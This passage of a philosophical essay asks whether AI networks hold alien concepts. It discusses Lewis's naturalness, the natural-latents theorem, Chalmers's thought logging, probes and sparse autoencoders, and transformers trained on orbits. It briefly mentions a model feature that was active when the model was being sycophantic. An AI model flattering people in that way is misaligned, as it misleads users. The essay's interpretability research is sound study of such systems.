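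In integration, we acquire the alien content ourselves. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects its new category, and people start calling such things "gloobish". If they use semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its light flashes", so the word's meaning includes a reference to the system. If they use metasemantic deference, the system only determines which property the word stands for, so if the system is picking out property P, "gloobish" means P.

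If the builders had wired the light to flash for geese, then on the first definition, being gloobish would have meant being a goose. On the second, the word as we actually use it still means P, so the wiring alone wouldn't have made geese gloobish.

Semantic deference is easy but provides almost no understanding. Someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and still not know what they mean. Similarly, someone could use the phrase "whatever makes feature 4,112 respond" without knowing what makes it respond.

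Metasemantic deference would bring the alien content into English, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that it would be easy to achieve. Deferring to someone may partly involve respecting her knowledge, and an AI system may not know anything. The ways people borrow meanings from each other might also fail for a machine's contents. If those contents depend on causal contact with other users, people might acquire them by interacting with the system for a while. But if they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may have no convention to join, because AI systems may be incapable of taking part in one.

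Even successful deference might leave everyone unable to recognize what a word refers to. A man who can't tell a ketch from a yawl can ask a sailor whether yawls are hard to handle, and his question will be about yawls. English could acquire the word "gloobish" in the same way, even if nobody could recognize a gloobish thing when the light was off. An inspector would need that ability as well as the word, and she could get it only through the kind of practice the forager had.

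### A rule against harm

Cappelen and Dever apply their argument to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. The law, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If an AI system has no concept of injury or harm, nobody can give it exactly this rule. They conclude that we have to settle whether a system's contents are alien before we can think about how to align its goals with ours.

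However, they don't think the rule is hopeless. Designers could look for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to harm. They could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine the concept's content, and consider what role the distinction between flourishing and other lives plays for us.

This tells designers where to look, but a concept can be related to human flourishing and still be a poor substitute for harm. Suppose the system's closest concept to harm depends on hospital admissions. A rule that used this concept would forbid many injuries, but it would also allow the system to ruin people by fraud and might forbid it to recommend an operation. The mushroom classifier's owners had the same problem with "decayed", which worked until someone photographed a shaggy ink cap.

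Designers would therefore have to find the cases in which the substitute doesn't match harm. They can start by testing what the system does, without first deciding whether its contents are alien. A system might share our concept of harm and disregard it, or lack the concept and still behave safely in every case that arose. So Cappelen and Dever overstate the point when they say the question about content has to come first.

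### Do language models have a world of their own?

In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), the philosopher of technology M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model combines its many representations into a stable, if imperfect, whole. She draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that a mind organizes what it receives into a unity, though she doesn't claim that a language model has a self. Since the model has no access to the things words refer to, its representations form what she calls "a world" rather than the world. The model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

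Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that this separate world is the kind of conceptual scheme that Davidson attacked. If the model's language were about another world, we would expect translation to fail, but we read its sentences easily. When it invents something, we call this a mistake because we take most of its other sentences to be about the same things we talk about. Denson thinks we share this common ground because the training text was written by people who lived in our world. Their individual beliefs don't pass intact into individual sentences, but together they shape what the model produces. He suggests that a model trained on enough writing from the Mediterranean coast might associate "mare" with childhood memories about as well as most English or Italian speakers do.

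In her response, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi denies that she is a relativist. Her main point is that people and machines have no experience in common, rather than untranslatability as such. In her view, they exchange text but not necessarily its meaning. A false citation is a mistake only for the people who read it, because the model has just produced a probable continuation. She distinguishes a human world, a machine world and a shared one, and compares our encounter with machines to meeting visitors from another planet, who would still approach us from their own world.

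Fazi is right that readers, not the model, apply the standard that makes an invented citation false. But she also says that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its encodings. The model computes every output from those encodings, so it is hard to see which outputs would fail this test. If none could, calling an output true would not distinguish it from any other output.

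Denson has the better argument about the sentences a model writes, but it doesn't extend to the states inside the model. He thinks the model's vectors are no more a language than a brain's electrical activity is, so translating them into words can neither succeed nor fail. An interpretability researcher can accept everything he says about the output and still ask what a particular feature represents. His argument also relies on human writing, which would be only a small part of the data-mining system's training data.

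### From possible to likely

Cappelen and Dever describe their paper as largely an attempt to convince readers that alien contents are possible, and they call the discussion of such contents at the end of *Going Whole Hog* (2025) speculation. Their case for possibility is good for single concepts, although Davidson had already conceded nearly as much. The map-making machine is less convincing, because we can imagine its later maps without being able to tell whether they still represent anything. If a robot could find its way with one of them, that would be good evidence that they still represent something. A translator could then start by comparing the marks on the map with the places where the robot turned.

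None of these arguments shows that alien contents are likely. The data-mining example only stipulates that no English predicate fits the factor. Nagel's argument makes it plausible that some truths are beyond us, but a machine could greatly outperform people at many tasks without representing any of those truths. Cappelen and Dever even give a reason to expect a good deal of familiar content, since people build these systems for tasks they find useful, such as telling ducks from other things or malignant tumours from benign ones. They describe present systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien".

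Surprising discoveries by AI systems are weak evidence too. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish concepts that humans can't represent from ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. They cite work on an "alien space of science", which consists of coherent lines of research that existing scientific communities would probably never have started. Scientists could still state and test a hypothesis from this space like any other. If the data-mining system found out what was shortening people's lives and a doctor could then explain it in a paragraph, the discovery would be new to medicine but still within human understanding.

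## The case that learners of the same world share concepts

The data-mining system's unknown factor appeared in hospital patients, migrating birds and an area of high pressure, which seem to have nothing in common. Some philosophers and mathematicians would expect few such categories, because only some groupings reflect real similarities in the world. Davidson thought that an interpreter has to assume a speaker is mostly right before she can translate him. On the rival view, translation works mainly because speaker and interpreter have learned from the same world.

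### Green, grue and quaddition

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) counts any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Your left shoe and the moon therefore share infinitely many properties, and sharing a property doesn't by itself make two things alike. But Lewis calls a small minority of properties natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and the property affects what they can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having unit electric charge is highly natural, and being metallic is less so.

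The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for an unnatural property. With 2100 as the cut-off, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Suppose a foreign speaker calls these emeralds "verd". If he means "green", he should expect emeralds dug up in 2101 to be green, but if he means "grue", he should expect them to be blue. Lewis holds that "green" is the better translation, other things being equal, because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not.

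In this case the linguist could also ask the speaker about 2101. Lewis discusses a harder case from Saul Kripke, in which questions may not help. "Quadding" two numbers gives the same answer as adding them, except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. Suppose the limit is so high that a student would give up before working out any sum with a number above it. No answer he would ever give shows whether he means to add or to quadd. Lewis thinks the student means to add by default, because adding is doing the same thing with every pair of numbers, while quadding is doing one thing below the limit and another above it. The student could mean to quadd only if he did something special, such as deciding to take it up to tease philosophers.

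### How naturalness answers the shifted readings

Lewis was replying to Hilary Putnam's argument about reinterpreting a whole theory at once. If an interpretation of our words only has to make our best theory true, then countless interpretations will qualify, including absurd ones, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Putnam added that we can't exclude the absurd ones by stating a further requirement, because the statement would consist of more words, which could also be reinterpreted.

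Lewis agrees that stating a further requirement will not settle what words refer to, but he thinks such a requirement holds whether or not anyone states it. In his view, reference depends partly on what speakers do and partly on how "eligible" a thing or property is to be referred to, and more natural properties are more eligible.

This gives a reason to reject Quine's proxy functions. On the shifted reading of the three-square board, whether "occupied" is true of a square depends on what is on another square. Lewis ranks properties that depend on a thing's surroundings as less natural. The normal reading is therefore better, although both readings make the same sentences true.

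He extends the idea from properties to objects. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at the edge of Bruce, a cat. A cat-shaped region that follows a few steps behind Bruce has no such edge, so it is a poor candidate for reference. A whole rabbit is a better candidate than its front half, since nothing changes abruptly at the rabbit's middle. The "cap" reading of the mushroom classifier's feature is also a better candidate than "facing surface of a cap", because a facing surface ends wherever the camera's view of the cap ends.

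The most natural interpretation isn't always right, because an interpretation also has to fit what the speaker does. The classifier's feature for dark, wet, collapsing flesh responds to healthy ink caps, which counts against reading it as "decay" even if decay is the more natural property. Lewis says eligibility must be balanced against fit, but he doesn't say how to weigh them.

It is also unclear how to measure naturalness. If the perfectly natural properties are those of physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in physical terms, "mushroom" will rank very low. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds implausible commitments in Lewis's use of naturalness and considers several replacements for it. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to do without perfectly natural properties, in the theory of reference and elsewhere.

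Lewis's view also doesn't predict what a network will learn. He holds that favouring natural properties is part of what it is to interpret someone correctly, and denies that people refer to these properties because they happen to be interested in them. On this view, an inspector should choose the more natural of two readings when both fit a feature, but the view gives her no reason to expect that any familiar reading will fit. If a feature's responses fit only a bizarre category, the bizarre reading is correct.

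### Latent variables that both sides must have

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell present a mathematical result about when two learners, Alice and Bob, can be sure of translating between their different internal models. Each model assigns probabilities to the same observations and explains them using latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable in a model that predicts how its molecules move.

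The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable M *mediates* between them if they are independent once we know M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

In other words, if we know M, we learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. They are related, because if the molecules in one chunk are moving fast, the molecules in the other probably are too. But once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds in one chunk don't help us predict those in the other.

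A latent variable R is *redundant* if each part alone determines its value. The entropy H(R | X₁) is the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains after we look at X₁. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. R is redundant to within ε if H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂) are both at most ε. Temperature roughly satisfies this condition too, since we can estimate it from either chunk. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that both mediates and is redundant a *natural latent*.

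Their main theorem says that any variable that mediates must determine any variable that is redundant. If M mediates to within ε_med and R is redundant to within ε_red, then with two parts

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The mediation error ε_med is the information that the two parts still share once we know M. If both errors are zero, R is a function of M.

To see why, suppose we know M but are still unsure about R. Learning X₁ would remove all but ε_red bits of that uncertainty, so X₁ contains the rest of the missing information. We could also learn R from X₂ to within ε_red bits, so all but ε_red bits of the missing information in X₁ must also be in X₂. X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits that aren't in M. Adding ε_red, ε_red and ε_med gives the bound.

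If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that mediates in Bob's model. She doesn't need to know anything else about how his model works. But the two models have to agree about the observations, because Alice's latent must be as easy to recover from each part under Bob's probabilities as under hers.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, her latent has to be natural. X₁ counts as a mediator, since once we know X₁, looking at it again tells us nothing new about X₂. Bob's latent could therefore be just X₁ or, by symmetry, just X₂. Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each be enough to determine it.

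### Two halves of a run of coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting 2,000 flips of a coin, in two halves of 1,000, without knowing its bias (the probability that it lands heads). Alice's latent is the bias, and she starts by treating every value as equally likely. Bob stores the number of heads in the first half and uses a formula to predict the second half from that number. His model has no variable for the bias, but with the right formula it gives every sequence of flips the same probability as hers.

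Both latents mediate exactly. If we know the bias, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first. If we know that Bob counted 620 heads in the first half, we also learn nothing more about the second half from the order in which they fell. Bob couldn't have used the number of heads in all 2,000 flips, because the halves are not independent given that total. If the total were 1,240, for example, 650 heads in the first half would mean exactly 590 in the second.

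Let R be the side that came up more often in the first half. The same side usually comes up more often in the second half, unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who saw only the second half would have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. By the theorem, the coin bias that Alice stores leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty. The real figure is no more than 0.058, because the first half determines R exactly and so adds no error. Bob's count also determines R exactly. Alice stores a probability and Bob stores a count, but both have the information needed for the concept "favours heads".

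Their finer distinctions don't translate as well. Someone who saw only the second half would still have roughly six of about ten bits of uncertainty about Bob's exact count, and no finite number of flips determines every digit of Alice's bias. So neither latent is natural by the strict definition. R isn't natural either, because it doesn't mediate. If we know only that the coin favours heads, the two halves still share about three bits of information, since we would expect many more heads in the second half after a first half with 900 heads than after one with 550.

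Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. This fits an older, looser definition, which only requires either part to tell us nearly as much about the latent as both parts together. The looser definition gives a weaker guarantee of translation, so they tried to prove that whenever a latent meets it approximately, some other latent meets the strict one about as well. They published a proof in 2025, but Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after working through it for about 20 hours. A year later, a note added to the original proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a new proof.

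### Do the two sides make the same predictions?

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay that applies natural latents to the meanings of words, Wentworth and Lorell admit that they don't know how to relax this requirement and that their first attempt failed.

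The essay includes a small test on a standard set of about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. The same clustering program was run twice from different starting points, and each run produced its own clusters. The program treats the measurements as independent within a cluster, which makes mediation exact. Redundancy held fairly well, because three of the four measurements were usually enough to tell which cluster a flower belonged to. Based on how closely the two conditions held, knowing a flower's cluster label from one run should leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other run in one direction, and 0.444 in the other. The actual uncertainty was 0.222 bits both ways, out of about 1.57 bits in a label.

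The result is encouraging, but the bounds don't account for the slight differences between the two runs' predictions. The two learners were also copies of one program using the same four measurements. A network and a mycologist differ far more, so a larger test would need to start with learners that have less in common.

According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the two sides need to agree only about some parts of the world. A mycologist knows how a mushroom smells, which the network doesn't, but the two can still agree about how one half of a photograph relates to the other half. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the mushroom classifier, though, because the classifier predicts the name of a species from a photograph, not the photograph itself. A network that generates pictures of mushrooms would be a better subject.

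Grue shows how much the theorem depends on this requirement. Suppose all the emeralds in a sealed mine are the same colour, either green or blue, and half will come out before 2100 and half after. Someone who expects the colour to stay the same can describe this in Goodman's vocabulary, using "bleen" for the reverse of grue (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green). If the early stones are grue, the late ones will be bleen. This description contains the same latent as ours, since knowing whether the early stones are grue is the same as knowing whether they are green. The theorem therefore lets us translate between the two vocabularies, but gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who expected grue emeralds to be followed by more grue emeralds would disagree with us about the stones of 2101, so the theorem would not apply to him. Lewis offers a reason to prefer green, whereas Wentworth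 and Lorell assume that the two sides already expect the same things.

### Do they divide the world into the same parts?

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, though they can describe these parts differently.

Dividing the same data differently can produce different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour of a bicycle as an example of redundancy, because anyone can tell the colour from any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph. If Alice divides the photograph into small patches, the shape of the frame isn't redundant, because one patch shows very little of it. But suppose Bob divides the same photograph into its red, green and blue brightness values. He can see the shape in any one of the three, but he can't tell the colour without combining them. On his division, the shape is redundant instead of the colour.

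In the essay on meaning, Wentworth says he is usually willing to assume that different learners will agree about which things are near each other in space and time. They could then divide the world by place and time. The assumption is plausible for cameras and people, but less clearly so for the data-mining system, whose records may not keep nearby things together. Dividing the world this way also resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, because it treats some divisions as better than others before any mathematics is done.

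### Concepts outside the theorem

A concept that fails the conditions may still be easy to translate. The number of white spots on a mushroom's cap isn't redundant, because nobody can count the spots by looking at the stem, but two people can easily talk about it. Under the theorem, failing the conditions means only that Alice has no guarantee that every possible Bob will have the information, so the theorem can't be used to show that any feature of a network is untranslatable. Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to be more complicated structures built from several natural latents, but they haven't yet shown how to build them.

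Even when the conditions hold, "translatable" means only that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. He has all the information he needs to work hers out, but the function may be extremely complicated. If Bob stores the whole sequence of heads and tails from the first half, for example, he has the information that the coin favours heads. But he may not have a concept of favouring heads, because he may never use that information separately. Similarly, a probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The guarantee becomes much stronger if Bob's latent is natural too, since each latent is then a function of the other.

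Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that still mediates between the parts, so a system that can pass only limited information from one part of a prediction to another has a reason to keep it and drop the rest. It also contains everything that can be read from each part separately, so a system that must handle missing or damaged data has a reason to track it. These reasons are not proofs, and they don't apply where no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if each part fixes some shared quantity and the parts are otherwise independent, which is rare.

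Quine describes two physical theories that differ over whether the universe drifts. No observation reveals the drift, so it isn't redundant, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that if one person's model contains it, anyone else's will. Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to a problem they credit to Quine, that different models can make the same predictions. They solve it for variables that several parts of the data reveal, but most of Quine's examples involve differences that no data reveal.

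### Whether naturalness begs the question

Lewis's reply to Putnam starts from the premise that our words have fairly definite meanings. He argues that what we say and do isn't enough to give them those meanings, so something else must contribute, and that natural properties are the best candidate. Quine would reject the premise, so as an argument against him this assumes what it needs to prove. Lewis treats the premise as common sense, more certain than any philosophical argument against it, and most people will agree with him. But if we accept the premise on those grounds, naturalness explains how meaning could be definite without being evidence that it is.

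Quine could also accept that green things resemble each other more than grue things do, and still ask why a word should refer to the more natural property. Lewis answers that for a word to have a certain content is just for the best interpretation to assign it that content, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. An opponent could define a rival notion of content that ignores naturalness, and no experiment on the speaker would show which notion was right. Still, Quine's conclusion needs its own premise, that real likenesses among things don't affect what words mean. He can't derive this premise from the fact that speakers behave the same way on both readings, since Lewis accepts that fact.

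The theorem about natural latents doesn't depend on this dispute, because it matches one learner's latent with another's without specifying what either refers to. If someone reinterprets Alice's and Bob's latents together so that both refer to something else, every equation stays true. An inspector could accept this if she only wanted to match a network's variable with one that a mycologist already uses, since the mycologist's own words could be reinterpreted in the same way.

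To say what the network's variable is about, she needs a principle like Lewis's. She could combine it with the principle that a unit represents whatever normally makes it respond, which rules out the shifted reading of the board. The second principle doesn't distinguish a cap from its facing surface, but naturalness favours the cap.

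## Whether a network has beliefs or a language to translate

Someone inspecting a classifier may know that a feature is about mushroom caps without knowing whether the classifier takes anything to be true of them. Davidson's interpreter needs that second kind of knowledge from the start, because she works from sentences that a speaker holds true.

It is hard to say what plays this part in a network. We could read the mushroom classifier's output "death cap" as the sentence "This is a death cap". But if the classifier has to pick a species for every photograph, it will also name one for a photograph of a bus. We could instead treat an active feature as assent to a one-word sentence, as Quine's linguist treats "Gavagai". This works for a feature that responds to white gills, since it is active for some photographs and not for others. But the features for "white", "brown", "cap" and "stem" may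 all be active at once, and we can't tell from a list of them whether the cap or the stem is white.

A language model will continue a fairy tale or a forged news report, so producing a sentence doesn't mean the model believes it. Researchers can ask a model direct questions, reword them, and check which answers stay the same. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that stable answers point to beliefs and compares unstable ones to cases where people half believe something.

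Cappelen and Dever's main reason for doubting that radical translation would work on machines was that nothing in a network counts as holding a sentence true. If they are right, Davidson's argument gives no reason to think that the network's concepts match ours, or that they don't. The classifier would still use its features to sort photographs, and researchers could still try to describe how. But they could no longer ask whether it has a false belief about ink caps or a different concept of decay, because it would have no beliefs.

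A theory of content might provide another standard for what counts as an error. Chalmers discusses teleological theories, on which a state represents what it correlated with while the system was evolving or learning. If a feature came to track decay during training, its response to a healthy ink cap would be a mistake. But the training photographs may not settle whether the feature tracked decay, since most of the rotten mushrooms in them were probably also dark and wet.

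### All the facts about Karl

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), a reply to Davidson, David Lewis described an interpreter who starts out knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the state of his brain. From that she has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour to work from.

Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out this task in real life. Chalmers points out that it is more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can record nearly everything a network computes. He calls the project computational interpretation. The researcher starts from a network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings, and tries to find the network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case.

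Chalmers thinks finding a network's concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition can play different roles. A network that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term aim called thought logging, in which a second system lists a network's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

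Chalmers widens the notion of an attitude to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. In this wider sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This makes it easier to find something belief-like in a network, but the finding then proves less. We can work out what the thermostat's two states are about without assuming that it is rational or mostly right. Davidson's conclusions concerned speakers with a large web of connected beliefs, and a network could have attitudes in Chalmers's sense without such a web.

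Lewis wanted the content of each belief expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. Chalmers adds that some contents might not be expressible in either, and that a log might need new notation to convey them, perhaps imperfectly. Notation alone wouldn't be enough to convey the look that the forager learned, so the log would also need photographs.

### What present tools could put in a log

Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophers' many theories of what gives a mental state its content. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. For example, a cell in the visual pathway represents an edge because edges make it fire. The second is that a state's content depends on its use, meaning what the state causes. He thinks information explains the content of perception well but that of abstract concepts such as democracy less well, and that use often doesn't settle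 which of several contents a state has. Many theories now combine the two ideas.

What a feature responds to and how the network uses it can suggest different translations. The classifier's "decay" feature carries information about dark, wet, collapsing flesh. Suppose that whenever it is active, later layers give less weight to the colour of the cap, which is sensible for a rotten mushroom. That use suggests "decay", but the feature's responses suggest something closer to "dark and wet". A theory that combines use and response would need a rule for which counts for more.

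Probes rely mainly on the information in a network's activations. Chalmers's example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board. Researchers trained probes to detect from its activations whether, for instance, a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile instead, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, so there was also evidence from how the network used those activations. However, each proposition needs its own probe and labelled examples. Probes find states that resemble beliefs, but it isn't clear how to find goals in the same way.

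Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that partly solves the problem of the white cap. They trained one probe to find names in a language model's activations and another to find countries, then used a third to match names with countries. With all three, they could extract statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But they still had to decide in advance to look for names, countries and the relation of living somewhere.

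Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions. Chalmers discusses one with 34 million features, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Someone could log the active features at every step, but the log wouldn't show how they combine into propositions, or whether the model believes those propositions or has them as goals. Some features may not be concepts. For example, one was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

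Evidence of use alone can also mislead. In an experiment Chalmers reports, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We would expect someone who believed the tower was in Rome to do both.

### Believing and merely accepting

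Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. Their best example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A mycologist who is unsure about a mushroom may accept that it is poisonous when deciding what to cook, but drop the assumption when only labelling a photograph. If she believed it was poisonous, she would treat it as poisonous whatever the stakes.

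A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" could succeed in either case. It might also have learned to detect what experts commonly believe, since most of those beliefs are true. Friedman and Duede cite a probe that seemed to detect truth but failed on sentences containing "not", because its training sentences were all affirmative. Later research did better, and one group found two directions in the activations, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated. The Othello results also depended on the researchers' categories, since probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours".

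Friedman and Duede would start with a model's behaviour and vary its instructions, the earlier conversation, and the tools it can use. They describe work by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read documents or took part in debates, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

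The experiment shows that a model's answers can depend on what it has recently read. It doesn't show whether the model has beliefs that change or has no beliefs, and Friedman and Duede say that the result can be stated without mentioning beliefs. To settle the question, researchers could record the activations while they changed the stakes. If the state that a probe reads as "true" changed with the stakes, it would look more like acceptance than belief. The objection therefore counts against the narrow tests used so far, but not against looking inside a network. Friedman and Duede largely agree, since they want to keep the internal tools and combine them with behavioural tests.

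### Translating a message by what a listener learns

Researchers can sometimes translate a machine's signals without deciding whether it has beliefs. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein studied artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other messages in a code of their own. They identified a message's meaning with the belief it would give a listener about the speaker's situation:

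β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

Here z is the message, x_a is the speaker's situation, and x_b is what the listener can already see. The formula gives the probability of each situation the speaker might be in after the listener receives the message. Two messages have the same meaning if they produce the same probabilities in every context where they occur. To translate a message, the method searches for a human phrase that produces nearly the same probabilities.

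Suppose a target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the speaker can see it. An agent sends one message in 90% of the cases where the target is on the left and 10% of those where it is on the right. A listener who knows this and receives the message will be 90% sure that the target is on the left. People playing the same game say "left" in 40% of the left cases and 2% of the right cases, and otherwise say "okay". A listener who knows this will be about 95% sure that the target is on the left if she hears "left", but only 38% sure if she hears "okay".

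The method measures the gap between two beliefs as their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. In this example the divergence is about 0.03 bits for "left" and 0.86 bits for "okay", so "left" is the better translation. Matching the message with what people usually say when the target is on the left would have given "okay".

The formula assumes an ideal listener who reasons perfectly from known habits of speech. As *Translating Neuralese* acknowledges, neither people nor agents generally calculate these probabilities explicitly, so the method doesn't require the agents to believe anything. Unlike Davidson's account, it also provides a measure of how badly a translation fails. If even the closest phrase leaves a large divergence, no phrase people already use does what the message does, though a longer description might.

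This method doesn't solve Quine's rabbit problem, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" give a listener exactly the same information about what is in front of the speaker, and so count as synonyms. The method also requires human speakers who face the same task as the agents. A feature inside the mushroom classifier sends its signal only to later layers, and no person has ever had to send a message to those layers.

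### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network that resists translation might have an unfamiliar scheme, or it might have no scheme at all. An experiment on planetary orbits shows how hard it can be to tell. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

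In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well, using the rule that each planet follows an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and falls with the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's account. They reasoned that if it had, it should easily learn new tasks whose answers depend on masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

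They made 100 small sets of examples, in which each answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network on each set. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. In another test, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits and had it predict the rest. It predicted the forces poorly, while a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted them well from the same number of examples.

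They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. From five samples of the network's predictions, the program produced five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. From the simple method's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law on the new task. They also conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it contained several laws of its own. All five samples came from one trained network and one set of test systems, so the network was computing the same function throughout. If no short formula fits that function, the search program may well return a different bad formula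 for each sample.

### An alien scheme or a patchwork of shortcuts

If the network had an alien scheme, it would group orbits consistently across many tasks, even if nobody had a name for the groups. If it had a patchwork, it would use separate shortcuts, such as one rule for planets far from the sun and another for planets near it. Researchers might then fail to translate the network as a whole because there was no single system to translate, though each shortcut could still be easy to describe in English.

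We can't tell from a poor score on Newton's concepts which of these we have, because the test compares the network with one set of concepts that the researchers chose. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in Othello they tried a second set. Their Othello transformer almost always chose a legal move, but on new tasks it often gave the same answer for different boards, especially if the same moves were legal on both. It scored 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs, where 1 means that it fully distinguished different boards.

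So the network seems to have partly grouped boards by which moves they allow. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), training teaches a network a distinction only if the distinction improves its predictions. To choose a legal next move, the network doesn't need to tell apart two boards that allow the same moves, so we would expect it to group them. This grouping is unusual, but the phrase "boards with the same legal moves" translates it completely.

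The network had learned about the board. After training on games, it could learn to identify which player had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without that training. This fits the earlier finding that probes can read the board from an Othello network and that changing the representation they read changes the network's moves. A network may use a representation in the task it was trained for but only partly use it when learning another task.

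For the orbits, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a coherent scheme that wasn't Newton's. The study first looked for why the original network had failed. That network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. After training, a probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from the network's representations of these symbols, with an R² of 0.86. Without a more accurate representation of position, the network would have had trouble working out the distances that Newton's law requires.

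Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see and used probes to look for the force on the planet and the measurements of its ellipse.

| Past positions visible | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
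|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network given a long stretch of the orbit represented the ellipse more accurately, as Kepler might have done, while one given only two positions represented the force more accurately. The networks with longer histories also made better predictions. A researcher who looked only for Newton's concepts in these networks might have called them a patchwork, even though they represented the orbit in a way that astronomers have understood for four hundred years.

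As with any probe, these scores don't show that a network uses the quantities to make its predictions. In these simulations the sun always has the same strength, so two successive positions are enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. The study also doesn't show that the original network used ellipses, since its poor map would have made them hard to fit too.

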